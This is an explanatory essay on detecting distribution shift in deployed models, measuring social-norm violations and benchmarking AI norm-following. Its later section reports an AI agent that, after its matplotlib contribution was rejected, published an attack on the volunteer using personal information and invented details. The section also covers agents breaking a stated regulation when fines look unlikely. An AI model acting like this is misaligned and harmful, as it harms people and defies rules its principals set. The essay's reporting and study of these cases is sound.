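The next step is to reduce each case to a few numbers. A photograph contains thousands, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, warn that standard tests get worse at detecting a change as the number of dimensions grows. They altered sets of pictures, for example by adding noise or removing some pictures of one kind, and compared ways of detecting the change. The best method overall was to test the outputs of a classifier already trained on the reference data. For a sepsis model, that would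 mean comparing risk scores instead of every blood test. But very different patients can have the same score, so a change in the patients may leave the scores unchanged.

The operator then applies a two-sample test, which measures how unlikely the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same source. Testing every input separately causes false alarms. If 100 independent inputs each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is over 99%. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each input then triggers an alarm only if a difference that large had less than a 0.05% chance of arising by luck, which makes small changes harder to detect.

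### Maximum mean discrepancy

Comparing averages is not enough to detect every change. Suppose every patient in the reference data had a temperature of 37°C, but half the recent patients are at 35°C and half at 39°C. The average is still 37°C, though none of the recent patients has a normal temperature.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such changes by comparing the averages of many functions of the data. One function is the squared distance from 37°C, which averages 0 in the old data and 4 in the new. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) defines MMD as the largest difference in averages that any function in a chosen class produces. The class has to be limited because an unrestricted function could pick out the exact points in one sample and make any two samples look different.

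Nobody has to search through all these functions. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), which credits the best-known version of the test to Gretton and colleagues, gives the square of MMD as a combination of three average similarities:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here E means the average, x and x′ are random cases from the reference data, and y and y′ are random cases from the recent data. The function k scores how similar two cases are. A common choice gives 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as the cases differ more. If both sets of data have the same distribution, cases are on average as similar across the two sets as within them, and MMD is 0.

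For the temperatures, let k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²). The average similarity is 1 within the old data and about 0.5 within the new data, because half of all random pairs in the new data match and the rest are four degrees apart. The average similarity between old and new data is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so MMD² ≈ 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.018 ≈ 1.46.

Two samples differ a little even when nothing has changed, so the operator needs to know how large an MMD could arise by chance. Software can estimate this by combining the two samples, then repeatedly splitting them at random and recalculating MMD. If only 1% of the random splits give an MMD at least as large as that of the original samples, the p-value is 0.01.

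### Testing the sepsis alerts

A much simpler test is enough for a yes-or-no output, such as whether a patient triggers a sepsis alert. In the 24 hospitals that Wong, Cao and colleagues studied, 953 of 10,159 patients a day had an alert three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, and 1,363 of 6,634 did three weeks after it. The shares are p₁ = 9.38% and p₂ = 20.55%, and the share in both groups together is p = 13.79%. The test divides the difference by its standard error, which is roughly how much the difference would vary by chance:

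z = (p₂ − p₁) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ) = 0.1116 / 0.00544 ≈ 20.5

By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant, because a value that extreme would occur only 5% of the time if nothing had changed. A z of 20.5 would practically never occur by chance.

However, the formula assumes independent observations, which these are not. Each figure summarises a week of daily counts, so a patient who stays all week is counted repeatedly, and someone with an alert on Monday is more likely to have one on Tuesday. Patients in the same hospital also share staff, laboratories and outbreaks. The formula therefore understates the uncertainty. If the data were only as informative as a seventh of that number of independent patients, z would fall to about 7.8 (20.5/√7). This difference would still be statistically significant, but a borderline one might not be.

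The conventional alarm level of 1.96 is also a poor choice for samples this large. If the hospitals had used the first week of the study as their reference, when 8.6% of patients had an alert, they would have had alarms in three of the next seven weeks. All three weeks were before the first COVID-19 case, and the share was between 9.4% and 9.6%, a difference few nurses would notice. An alarm level of 4 would have avoided those alarms and still caught the change in the week after the first case, when z reached 4.8, at least a week before Michigan switched its alerts off. But it is easy to pick 4 in hindsight. A hospital has to set the level from its own quiet periods, and a higher level means fewer false alarms but later warnings.

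### What the alarm leaves open

An alarm about the sepsis alerts would not have shown whether the alerts were correct. If the share of correct alerts was initially 12%, the rate found at Michigan before the pandemic, about 114 of the 953 earlier daily alerts were correct. If all 410 additional alerts were wrong, that share fell to about 8%. If all were correct, it rose to 38%. The test gives a z of 20.5 in both cases.

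People therefore have to investigate whether the shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to distinguish recent cases from reference cases, then having an expert label the cases it most confidently identifies as recent. If the original system does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. For sepsis, doctors could review the records of the patients who least resemble those of the previous autumn. The system's error rate on these patients wouldn't apply to the whole hospital, because they were chosen for being unusual.

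The cause may simply be a software fault, such as Hodge and colleagues' example of a program that assumes temperatures are in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. They recommend deciding before deployment what to do immediately after an alarm, how to assess its effects and how to correct the problem. Without such a plan, a hospital with an excellent detector could still leave a faulty model running while people argue about who may turn it off.

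### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a shift detector on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. The detector monitored a model that predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, using 91 inputs such as laboratory results and blood transfusions. After trying several detectors on artificially altered data, they chose one that applies maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs.

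The detector found shifts between age groups and between patients admitted from different places, such as nursing homes, but not between men and women. It raised an alarm when a model trained at community hospitals was moved to academic hospitals, but not when a model was moved the other way. At one hospital, it also detected changes in how often doctors ordered BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots). These changes affected the model's performance, and its AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

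In February 2015, two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. The detector found no shift, even though a new version of a test seems much more likely to disrupt the model than a change in how often doctors order one. The detector monitored the model's outputs, so the switch presumably had little effect on them. A list of known changes at a hospital is therefore an unreliable guide to which ones will affect a model.

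The detector also found no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. It found one only when the researchers used a rolling window, which tested the most recent 14 days and moved forward a day at a time. The shift appeared in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown. Pooling several months can hide a short disturbance. If 10% of patients trigger an alert in each of five months and 20% do in an equally busy sixth, the average is only 11.7%. A shorter window avoids this but contains fewer patients, so chance affects the result more.

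Subasri and colleagues then replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 to test whether updating the model helped. Updating it after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. The best results came from using the previous 60 days of data, while training for too long made the model forget older patterns. The finding that updating helped is more credible than the reported size of the benefit, a gain in AUROC of 0.44 over the unchanged model. That gain is hard to believe because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, barely better than guessing.

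An alarm needs no labels (records of the right answers), but this kind of updating does. A hospital can supply labels for patient deaths within two weeks. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tried to adapt models without new labels, using intensive care records from a Boston hospital. A sepsis model trained on patients from 2008–2010 had an AUROC up to 0.09 lower on patients from 2017–2019. Methods that adapted models using unlabelled recent records did not consistently improve on ordinary training, but training on more recent labelled records mostly helped.

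### A change that no input test can detect

Some changes cannot be detected from a system's inputs. For example, an office program might deliver messages between colleagues, with the time each message is written as its only input. It delivers every message immediately, which suits everyone. Over the next year, the staff come to see evening messages as rude and think the program should hold them until morning. Senders keep writing at the same hours because they don't see the time of writing as the problem.

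| Time of writing | Share of messages before | Share after | Right action before | Right action after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 80% | 80% | Deliver | Deliver |
| Evening | 20% | 20% | Deliver | Hold until morning |

The program was right every time before the change and is right 80% of the time after it. The inputs have the same distribution, so their true MMD is 0, and a test on them will raise an alarm no more often than by chance. Collecting more data makes no difference. Testing the outputs doesn't help either, because the program still does the same thing with the same messages.

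Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even an operator who knows everything about the old inputs and answers, and everything about the new inputs, can't work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without assuming enough about the shift to determine how the new answers depend on the inputs.

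### Estimating accuracy without answers

Several methods estimate accuracy without labels by making such an assumption. Importance weighting assumes a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the same input still calls for the same answer. Suppose a vision system correctly classifies 95% of daytime pictures and 70% of night pictures. Its accuracy is 92.5% on a test set in which 90% of the pictures are from daytime. If only half of the pictures in use are from daytime, its estimated accuracy is (95% + 70%)/2 = 82.5%. This estimate is wrong if the system has become worse at night pictures, perhaps because of a scratched lens. For the office program, the method would still give an accuracy of 100%.

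Garg and colleagues use the classifier's confidence instead. If a classifier was right in 90% of test cases, they find the confidence level it exceeded in 90% of the test cases. If it exceeds that level in only 80% of recent cases, they estimate its new accuracy at 80%. In their experiments, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They acknowledge that the method must fail for some shifts, as their proof implies. It fails, for example, when a classifier remains just as confident about answers that have become wrong.

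An estimate of a model's performance can mislead if it rests on a wrong assumption about what has changed. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault records zeros for people who listen as much as ever. They simulated both changes and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. One method was importance weighting, and another was optimal transport, which matches recent subscribers to earlier ones and reuses the earlier answers. Reusing them makes sense if only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

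| Simulated change | Assuming the old score still holds | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the kind of change it assumes and badly for the other. When both changes happened together, assuming that the old score still held was more accurate than using either method. Leest and colleagues generally got better estimates by checking separately for faults in the data pipeline and including them in the calculation. This requires software that records, for example, whether two database tables matched correctly.

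### How common is concept shift?

These limits matter because changes in the relation between inputs and answers are not rare. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found many such changes in American census data and in traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of settings in which a model trained in one place or period lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy in another. They attributed the loss mainly to concept shift in 80% of the pairs (87.2% by another count in the same paper). For example, a model trained on Californians to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and concept shift accounted for 89% of that loss.

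The likely reason is that a census record contains a person's job and education but little about the local economy, so the same record can go with a high income in California and a lower one in Puerto Rico.

These figures may not apply to typical systems in use. Liu, Wang and colleagues selected pairs with large losses and looked mostly at changes of place. In their main example of a change over time, a model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 data and 2017 data, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of that loss. A detector that monitors inputs may therefore be more useful to a hospital that keeps its own model for years than to one that buys a model from another region. Even so, the evidence is strong enough that an operator shouldn't take the absence of an alarm as proof that a system still works.

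### When the norm is what changed

Liu, Wang and colleagues expect concept shift to be less common in images and language, where people work out the right answer from the input itself. This is reasonable for a picture of a cow, which will still show a cow next year, but less so when the label is a judgement such as "rude" or "suitable for work", because people can change their minds about a joke even if its wording stays the same.

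A changed norm is also harder to detect than most other concept shifts, because the correct answer may never reach the system's records. A bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but the office program has no comparable record that a message sent at 9 p.m. was unwelcome, since colleagues may just think less of the sender without saying so. The program's stored labels all date from when evening messages were acceptable, so it would still get a perfect score on its old test, and retraining on them would teach it the old norm again.

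A new norm sometimes changes behaviour in ways a detector can find. Staff might mute their notifications in the evening or write less at night. But the same signs could mean that the office has less work. An operator can also look for relevant events outside the system's data, as Uber's emergency team does. This works better for a shooting or a flood than for a gradual change in manners.

The most direct method is to ask people. If staff judged a random sample of 200 recent deliveries and accepted 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, easily small enough to show that the program is no longer right every time. The judges would have to be current staff, because outsiders or former employees might apply the old norm and approve every delivery.

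## How are violations of social norms counted and tested?

The number of violations staff find in a sample of the office program's deliveries depends partly on how the question is worded. They might be asked for a fact, such as whether a message arrived late in the evening, or for a judgement, such as whether it should have waited until morning.

### Describing an item and judging it

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether the two kinds of question lead to the same count. They invented four written rules: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. The dress-code programs compared earlier with nudity filters come from this study.

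For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 pictures or comments and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Twenty people looked at each item without seeing the rule and said whether it had each of the three features. If a person found any of them, the researchers counted that person's answer as a violation. Another twenty people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

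Logically, the two procedures should give the same result, but people found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. Among meals whose features people already disagreed about, the figure was 63%.

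A gap like this can change the label a picture receives. Suppose 11 of 20 people say that a skirt is short, but only 8 of 20 say that it breaks a rule against short skirts. A majority vote would then make the same picture a violation in one dataset and acceptable in the other.

Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether the people who described the items simply lacked context. They told another group that, for example, the clothes were for an office or school, but a significant difference remained. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether a rule was broken, because a wrong verdict is more likely to harm someone than a wrong description. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

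They also trained classifiers on each set of labels. The ones trained on descriptions were less accurate and harsher when measured against people's direct judgements. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did from adding 20–40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the training data.

The gap appeared under all four rules, so it is probably real, but its size may differ in other settings. The participants judged invented rules with nothing at stake, and Mechanical Turk workers may vary less than the general public. Direct judgements are also not always the right standard. The parent of a diabetic child, for example, might apply the meal policy much more strictly than a stranger on a website. Anyone who publishes a count of violations should therefore state who the judges were and what question they answered.

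### A bank of situations

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains about 155,000 social norms that depend on the situation. For example, it is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while working. Annotators in the United States were given a setting and a behaviour, and asked for circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected.

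To use NormBank as a test, researchers give a system a behaviour and its circumstances and count how often it picks the annotators' label. The best model in 2023 scored 75.4%, but it was a small language model far weaker than today's, so the score is only of historical interest.

The answer key is a more lasting problem. When Ziems and colleagues showed outside raters some of the situations annotators had written, the raters considered only 55% of them fully correct. This is NormBank's closest equivalent to a human baseline, and it is lower than the 61% for situations written by a version of GPT-3, which may have been easier to agree with because they were more typical. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One annotator, probably familiar with the tradition, marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another who didn't know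 the tradition marked it as unexpected.

The label "unexpected" also covers forbidden behaviour and behaviour that is merely very unlikely. Reading a dictionary in a café is unusual, but nobody would think badly of a customer for doing it. A high score on NormBank could therefore come from knowing what people usually do, which, as with the Ik hunters, is different from knowing what they disapprove of.

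### First-person videos

EgoNormia, a 2025 test, uses first-person videos of everyday scenes. The model chooses the most appropriate next action from a list, and its score is the share of choices that match the answer key.

In *EgoGapBench*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 543 of these questions, all from scenes with another person present. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 56.7% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.9%. They then replaced the option "none of the above" with something that another person in the scene was doing. Gemini chose the new option more than half the time, and its score fell to 32.4%. When the replacement was an action from an unrelated video, its score fell only to 62.6%, so the model tended to choose the other person's action specifically because it was visible in the scene.

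Jung and colleagues report no human score for those 543 questions. On their own test of the same weakness, one person scored 94.5% on a sample of 200 questions, while the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 66.1% on the full test. A model's score on a multiple-choice test thus depends heavily on how tempting the wrong answers are. A robot in a real kitchen also has no list of options to choose from.

EgoNormia's answer key is disputed too. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had researchers review the key. The reviewers frequently disagreed with it, often because the official answer neglected safety or coordination. In one video, a person is mowing a lawn, and the official next step is to rake up the clippings. The reviewers thought the person should finish the strip they were mowing.

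In Li and colleagues' own test, the model proposes actions instead of choosing from a list, and supports them with reasons and visible facts. Software then scores how closely all of these match the annotators' versions, from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 scored highest of 12 models, at 0.385.

People also scored low on this measure. Three people each named one action for the same 30 videos, and their actions had an average similarity of 0.257 to the annotators' actions. GPT-5.1 scored 0.386 over the full set of 190 videos, but the people and the models worked under different conditions, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.1 follows social norms better than people do. It does suggest that a reasonable action can score low because the annotators hadn't listed it. Any two of the three people matched the same listed action in only 50% to 63% of the videos.

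### Norms that nobody mentions

Most norms rule out some actions and leave many others open. A test for violations therefore has to recognise unacceptable actions but doesn't need a single best answer. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in simulated scenes where a model plans a robot's actions. The robot has an ordinary goal, such as reaching a place across a road, and can get there by the crosswalk or by a route that breaks the norm. The instructions don't mention the norm.

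Zhao and colleagues use 550 scenes, 50 for each of 11 kinds of task, including waiting in a queue, not interrupting people and washing used dishes. They score the goal and the norm separately, and a violation along the way counts even if the robot later reaches its goal.

Across 1,650 trials, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In 779 trials, the model reached the goal but broke the norm, and a test of task success alone would have counted these as successes.

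Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro various kinds of help.

| Help | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant objects and their positions | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

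With the description, which didn't state any norm, Gemini followed the norm almost as often as it did with the rule itself. It had apparently learned most of these norms but failed to recognize that they applied. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) supports this interpretation. When asked directly about five norms, the much older GPT-4o answered correctly 98.75% of the time from text and 92.5% from images. However, the people who wrote NormAct's descriptions included only the details they considered relevant, and that selection is itself a strong hint.

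One of the 11 tasks tests the privacy norm of staying out of private rooms. The three models followed it in 0.7% of trials without help and in 71.3% when they had the rule. This task covers only physical privacy, while Goel and Gurevych's test, which uses a shopping list of office supplies and personal items, covers information that an agent passes on.

NormAct's main weakness is that its short plans and synthetic scenes are far from real life. Every scene has a verified solution that reaches the goal and follows the norm, but the main results include no human score. Some of the norms are also debatable for a robot, such as washing used dishes, which the models never did without help. Most people would think badly of a colleague who left a dirty cup in a shared sink, but some owners might prefer a robot that does only what they ask. NormAct also uses familiar norms, whereas *NormGym* (2026)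 tests whether models can learn norms through interaction.

### Models as judges of conversations

People can't read every conversation a chatbot has, so researchers increasingly use other language models to look for violations. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) started from an existing collection of norms from many countries and generated 40 prompts for each norm. The prompts varied in what the user wanted, how the norm came up and whether the country was named. After a chatbot replied, one model picked out the norms relevant to the prompt, and another decided whether the reply violated any of them.

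One method distinguishes a chatbot's bad advice about social norms from its own violations of them. Telling a guest in Egypt to finish everything on the plate is bad advice, because leaving a little food shows appreciation for the host. Asking a Canadian user intrusive questions about money is an example of the chatbot itself violating a norm.

Cheng and colleagues ran the test in May and June 2025. Depending on the type of norm and whether the prompt named the country, the violation rate was 4–7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11–15% for GPT-4o and 16–23% for Gemini 2 Flash. The rates were lower for norms from Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for norms from China or South Korea. Newer models have since replaced all three.

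There is no human baseline, so it is unclear how often a well-meaning person would give the same bad advice. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that human experts have yet to check the judges. This matters most when violations are rare. Let r be the true share of replies that violate a norm, s the share of violations that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

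m = sr + f(1 − r)

Suppose the judge catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies. A chatbot that never violates a norm would have a measured violation rate of 5%. A chatbot with a true rate of 20% would have a measured rate of 0.8 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 20%, which is correct only because the two kinds of error cancel out. With such a judge, Claude's 4–7% could be almost all false alarms, while most of Gemini's violations would be real.

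To estimate s and f, researchers could ask people from the relevant country to judge a random sample of replies, including some that the model didn't flag. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check on NormAct, which uses GPT-4o-mini to score the robot's language in four of the tasks. One person agreed with the automatic score on 238 of 240 outputs. But GPT-4o-mini had an easier task, because it applied fixed criteria for a known norm. The judges in *Cultural Compass* first have to find the relevant norm, and they can't find one that is missing from the collection.

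### Rare situations

Even with perfect judges, an overall score can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a system has 10,000 encounters, 10 of which are emergencies. If it fails in all 10 and handles the rest correctly, it scores 99.9%. A second system that handles every emergency correctly but makes 20 small mistakes in ordinary encounters scores 99.8%. Anyone choosing by overall score would pick the first system, even though it fails in every emergency.

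The remedy is to report emergencies separately, where the two systems score 0% and 100%. But a perfect record in a few emergencies is still weak evidence. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 100 emergencies without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 emergencies without a violation. If there is one violation, it needs about 47,000 emergencies.

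Only relevant trials count towards this total. If 0.1% of encounters are emergencies, observing 30,000 emergencies requires 30 million encounters. The driverless fleet imagined earlier, which meets one emergency scene every 10,000 miles, would need to drive 300 million miles. At two million miles a week, that would take nearly three years. The company would update its software many times in those years, making much of the record out of date.

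Simulations and staged tests can supply relevant trials much faster, but the trials may not be independent. If a model passed all 550 of NormAct's scenes, the formula would give an upper bound of about 0.5% on its violation rate. But the 50 scenes of each of the 11 kinds come from a single template, with different objects and viewpoints. If a model that passes one scene of a kind nearly always passes the other 49, the test amounts to 11 trials, and the exact upper bound is about 24%. Neither bound applies to kinds of situations that the test leaves out.

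### Incident databases and complaints

Incident databases are useful because they include situations that no tester thought of. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that links news articles to entries on AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Zoox Recalls Self-Driving Cars After Smoke Detection Failure at Emergency Scene*, covers the robotaxi that drove into a smoky fire scene. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and classified the event as an incident that affected government and harmed the public interest. The entry carries a disclaimer that the summary and classification should not be reported as the OECD's official views.

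A single well-documented entry proves that a failure can happen, and a group of similar entries may point to a common cause. If the reports are accurate and contain no duplicates, their number is also the minimum number of violations. The Zoox entry gives no failure rate because it does not record how many times the vehicles faced the same situation. The company's search of its own records does not give a rate either.

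The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = exposures × violation rate × share of violations reported

Suppose two cities count how often driverless cars illegally pass school buses. One uses cameras on its buses, as Austin does, and the other relies on complaints from parents.

| | Encounters with stopped buses | Violation rate | Violations | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
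| City with cameras | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| City without cameras | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 2% | 10 |

The city without cameras has fewer reports but 25 times as many violations. Dividing reports by encounters doesn't correct the comparison, since it gives 1.8% for the city with cameras and 0.1% for the city without them. The city without cameras would also need to know what share of violations parents report, which it could estimate by sending observers to a random sample of bus stops.

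Complaints also miss the many violations that people punish silently, as with the tactless coupon and the evening messages. Unlike sales figures and delivery logs, a complaint shows that somebody disapproved. But it may express only one person's preference, and complaints can rise after a news story or the addition of a "report" button even if the system hasn't changed.

An engineer can still turn a complaint into a test. After a report of one car in heavy smoke, for example, the engineer could simulate hundreds of streets with different amounts of smoke, some with cones and some without. The engineer would then know how many times the car faced such conditions as well as how many times it failed.

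## Can AI agents learn the norms of a community they enter?

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a small code change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the project, rejected the change, and the agent published an article attacking him. He gives his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Programmers download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and volunteers review every proposed change. After a surge of poor AI-generated submissions, the project began to require that a person who understands the code take responsibility for it.

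The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people set up an AI agent on their own computer and leave it to act online. Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about AI, notes that the agent had picked a task labelled "Good first issue", a label that projects use for easy jobs suited to beginners. Shambaugh closed the request and explained that the task was for human contributors.

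The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* explains a similar rule in another community. Beginners' tasks exist to help people learn through practice and feedback, and an AI tool adds nothing to that, so even a perfect solution from an agent would violate the norm.

The agent's article of about 1,100 words accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, drew on his past contributions and personal information found online, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (crabby-rathbun, 2026), the agent wrote that open source should be about "code quality, not contributor identity", and planned to document future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". It later apologised, but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

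Shambaugh had told the agent the rule, so it didn't have to guess. It treated the rule as an injustice, and then broke a much more widely known norm against publicly attacking a volunteer who declines your work. Its training text must have contained that norm, along with many angry posts by people who ignored it.

### The operator's part

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously about a week later and described it as a "social experiment". Shambaugh reprints the statement in a later post. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. After the complaints came in, the operator's whole response was "you should act more professional".

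OpenClaw agents take their personality from a plain-English file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", along with an instruction not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. His best evidence is that the attack came 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of recorded activity, which continued at regular intervals day and night. But nobody can verify the operator's statement, and Willison points out that it is trivial to prompt an agent to do this kind of thing. If the operator did, the case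 is mostly about a person using a new tool for harassment. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so the case isn't evidence against any one model.

Shambaugh argues that reputation, which keeps people fairly honest, does not constrain an agent that its owner can copy, edit or delete. The owner would normally face sanctions instead, but this owner stayed anonymous.

Agents that send email and make purchases for ordinary users now also encounter local rules like matplotlib's, and even a friendly message can break one. Willison recalls that in December 2025 a project called AI Village sent well-known open-source developers "acts of kindness" that wasted their time.

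### When the rule is stated

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) tested twelve models to see how agents usually treat a rule they have been given, which one incident with an unknown model can't show. Each model played a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system and had to recommend one of five suppliers of toner. Three suppliers charged $2,800 to $3,100. The other two had an environmental certificate, charged $5,200 and $5,800, and were slower.

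In the strictest version, the agent's instructions said that a regulation "now requires" certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. With no mention of a fine, ten of the models always complied, and the other two complied 96% and 83% of the time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%.

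The cheapest certified supplier costs exactly $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. If p is the chance of a fine, breaking the rule therefore saves, on average,

2,400 − 2,400p = 2,400(1 − p)

The expected payoff from breaking the rule is positive unless a fine is certain, so an agent that treats the fine as a price will break the rule. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a well-known study of daycare centres, where more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness.

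What happened to other companies also affected compliance. In a version that mentioned the regulation without the word "requires" and kept the same small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time. That rose to 92% when its instructions added that another company had been fined. News that another company had escaped an audit had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant in only two models. Compliance fell the most when the user was in a hurry to meet a deadline, to 9% or less in every model.

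Okamoto and colleagues report overall compliance of 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model, but these figures do not measure how often the models broke the law.

The average covers three wordings, one of which describes certification as "not mandatory", so choosing the cheap supplier breaks no rule. The results for deadlines and for other companies' fines come from the version that only mentions the regulation, which leaves the duty unclear. The strict wording gives the clearest evidence. Under it, nine of the twelve models still complied at least 84% of the time when told that enforcement was weak. Each percentage for a single condition comes from at most 25 trials and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

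### Learning a hidden rule from silence

All twelve models were given the rule, or at least its subject, in their instructions, but newcomers to a real group often get neither. Wynn and colleagues recreated the newcomer's situation in an experiment to test normative competence, the ability to work out from interaction which norms a group enforces and to follow them.

Two established members and a newcomer, all language models, discuss hard multiple-choice questions over three rounds. The members follow a hidden norm. If the newcomer's last message follows it too, they share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise, each replies only "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and then takes part more and more.

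The 48 norms are deliberately pointless, so that a model can't know them from its training. Thirty-eight concern ordinary features of a text, such as including a dagger symbol, writing fewer than 30 words or using the word "true" exactly twice. The other ten use invented words. Members might start every message with "gramblix", or write "drendal" instead of "and".

A newcomer given only a memory of its last ten discussions hardly ever followed the norm and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. A version of Claude Sonnet given the same memory followed norms little better. Wynn and colleagues then tried four designs for a normative module, a separate step that rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out.

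| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the members' conversations, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the supposed norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares the members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones to find the rule |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the norm is and how strongly they enforce it |

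The simplest approach, Direct Edit, did best, following the norm about 61% of the time. More elaborate reasoning about the members helped little. Adding estimates of what each member thought the newcomer knew raised the Theory of Mind module's score on six norms from 20.0% to 21.1%.

Norms that required one small insertion were the easiest, averaging 61%, while those that required an exact number of words or paragraphs averaged 17%. Some of that difference probably comes from counting errors, which a model can make even when it has learned the rule. Other differences are harder to explain. With one model, Direct Edit started 62% of messages with "gramblix" when that was the norm, but only 1.6% with "zorbax" when that was the norm instead.

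The modules' designs may not account for all of the improvement, because the prompts also differed. The newcomer with only a memory was told to restore dialogue if others wouldn't engage, but got no hint that a hidden rule was the reason. Three of the modules got that hint, and two of those were also told to look for features such as symbols and formatting. The Contrastive module's rewriting prompt banned special characters, although about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. Direct Edit succeeded without a hint about a rule, since matching the members' style was enough to satisfy many of the norms.

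### Copying the wrong habits

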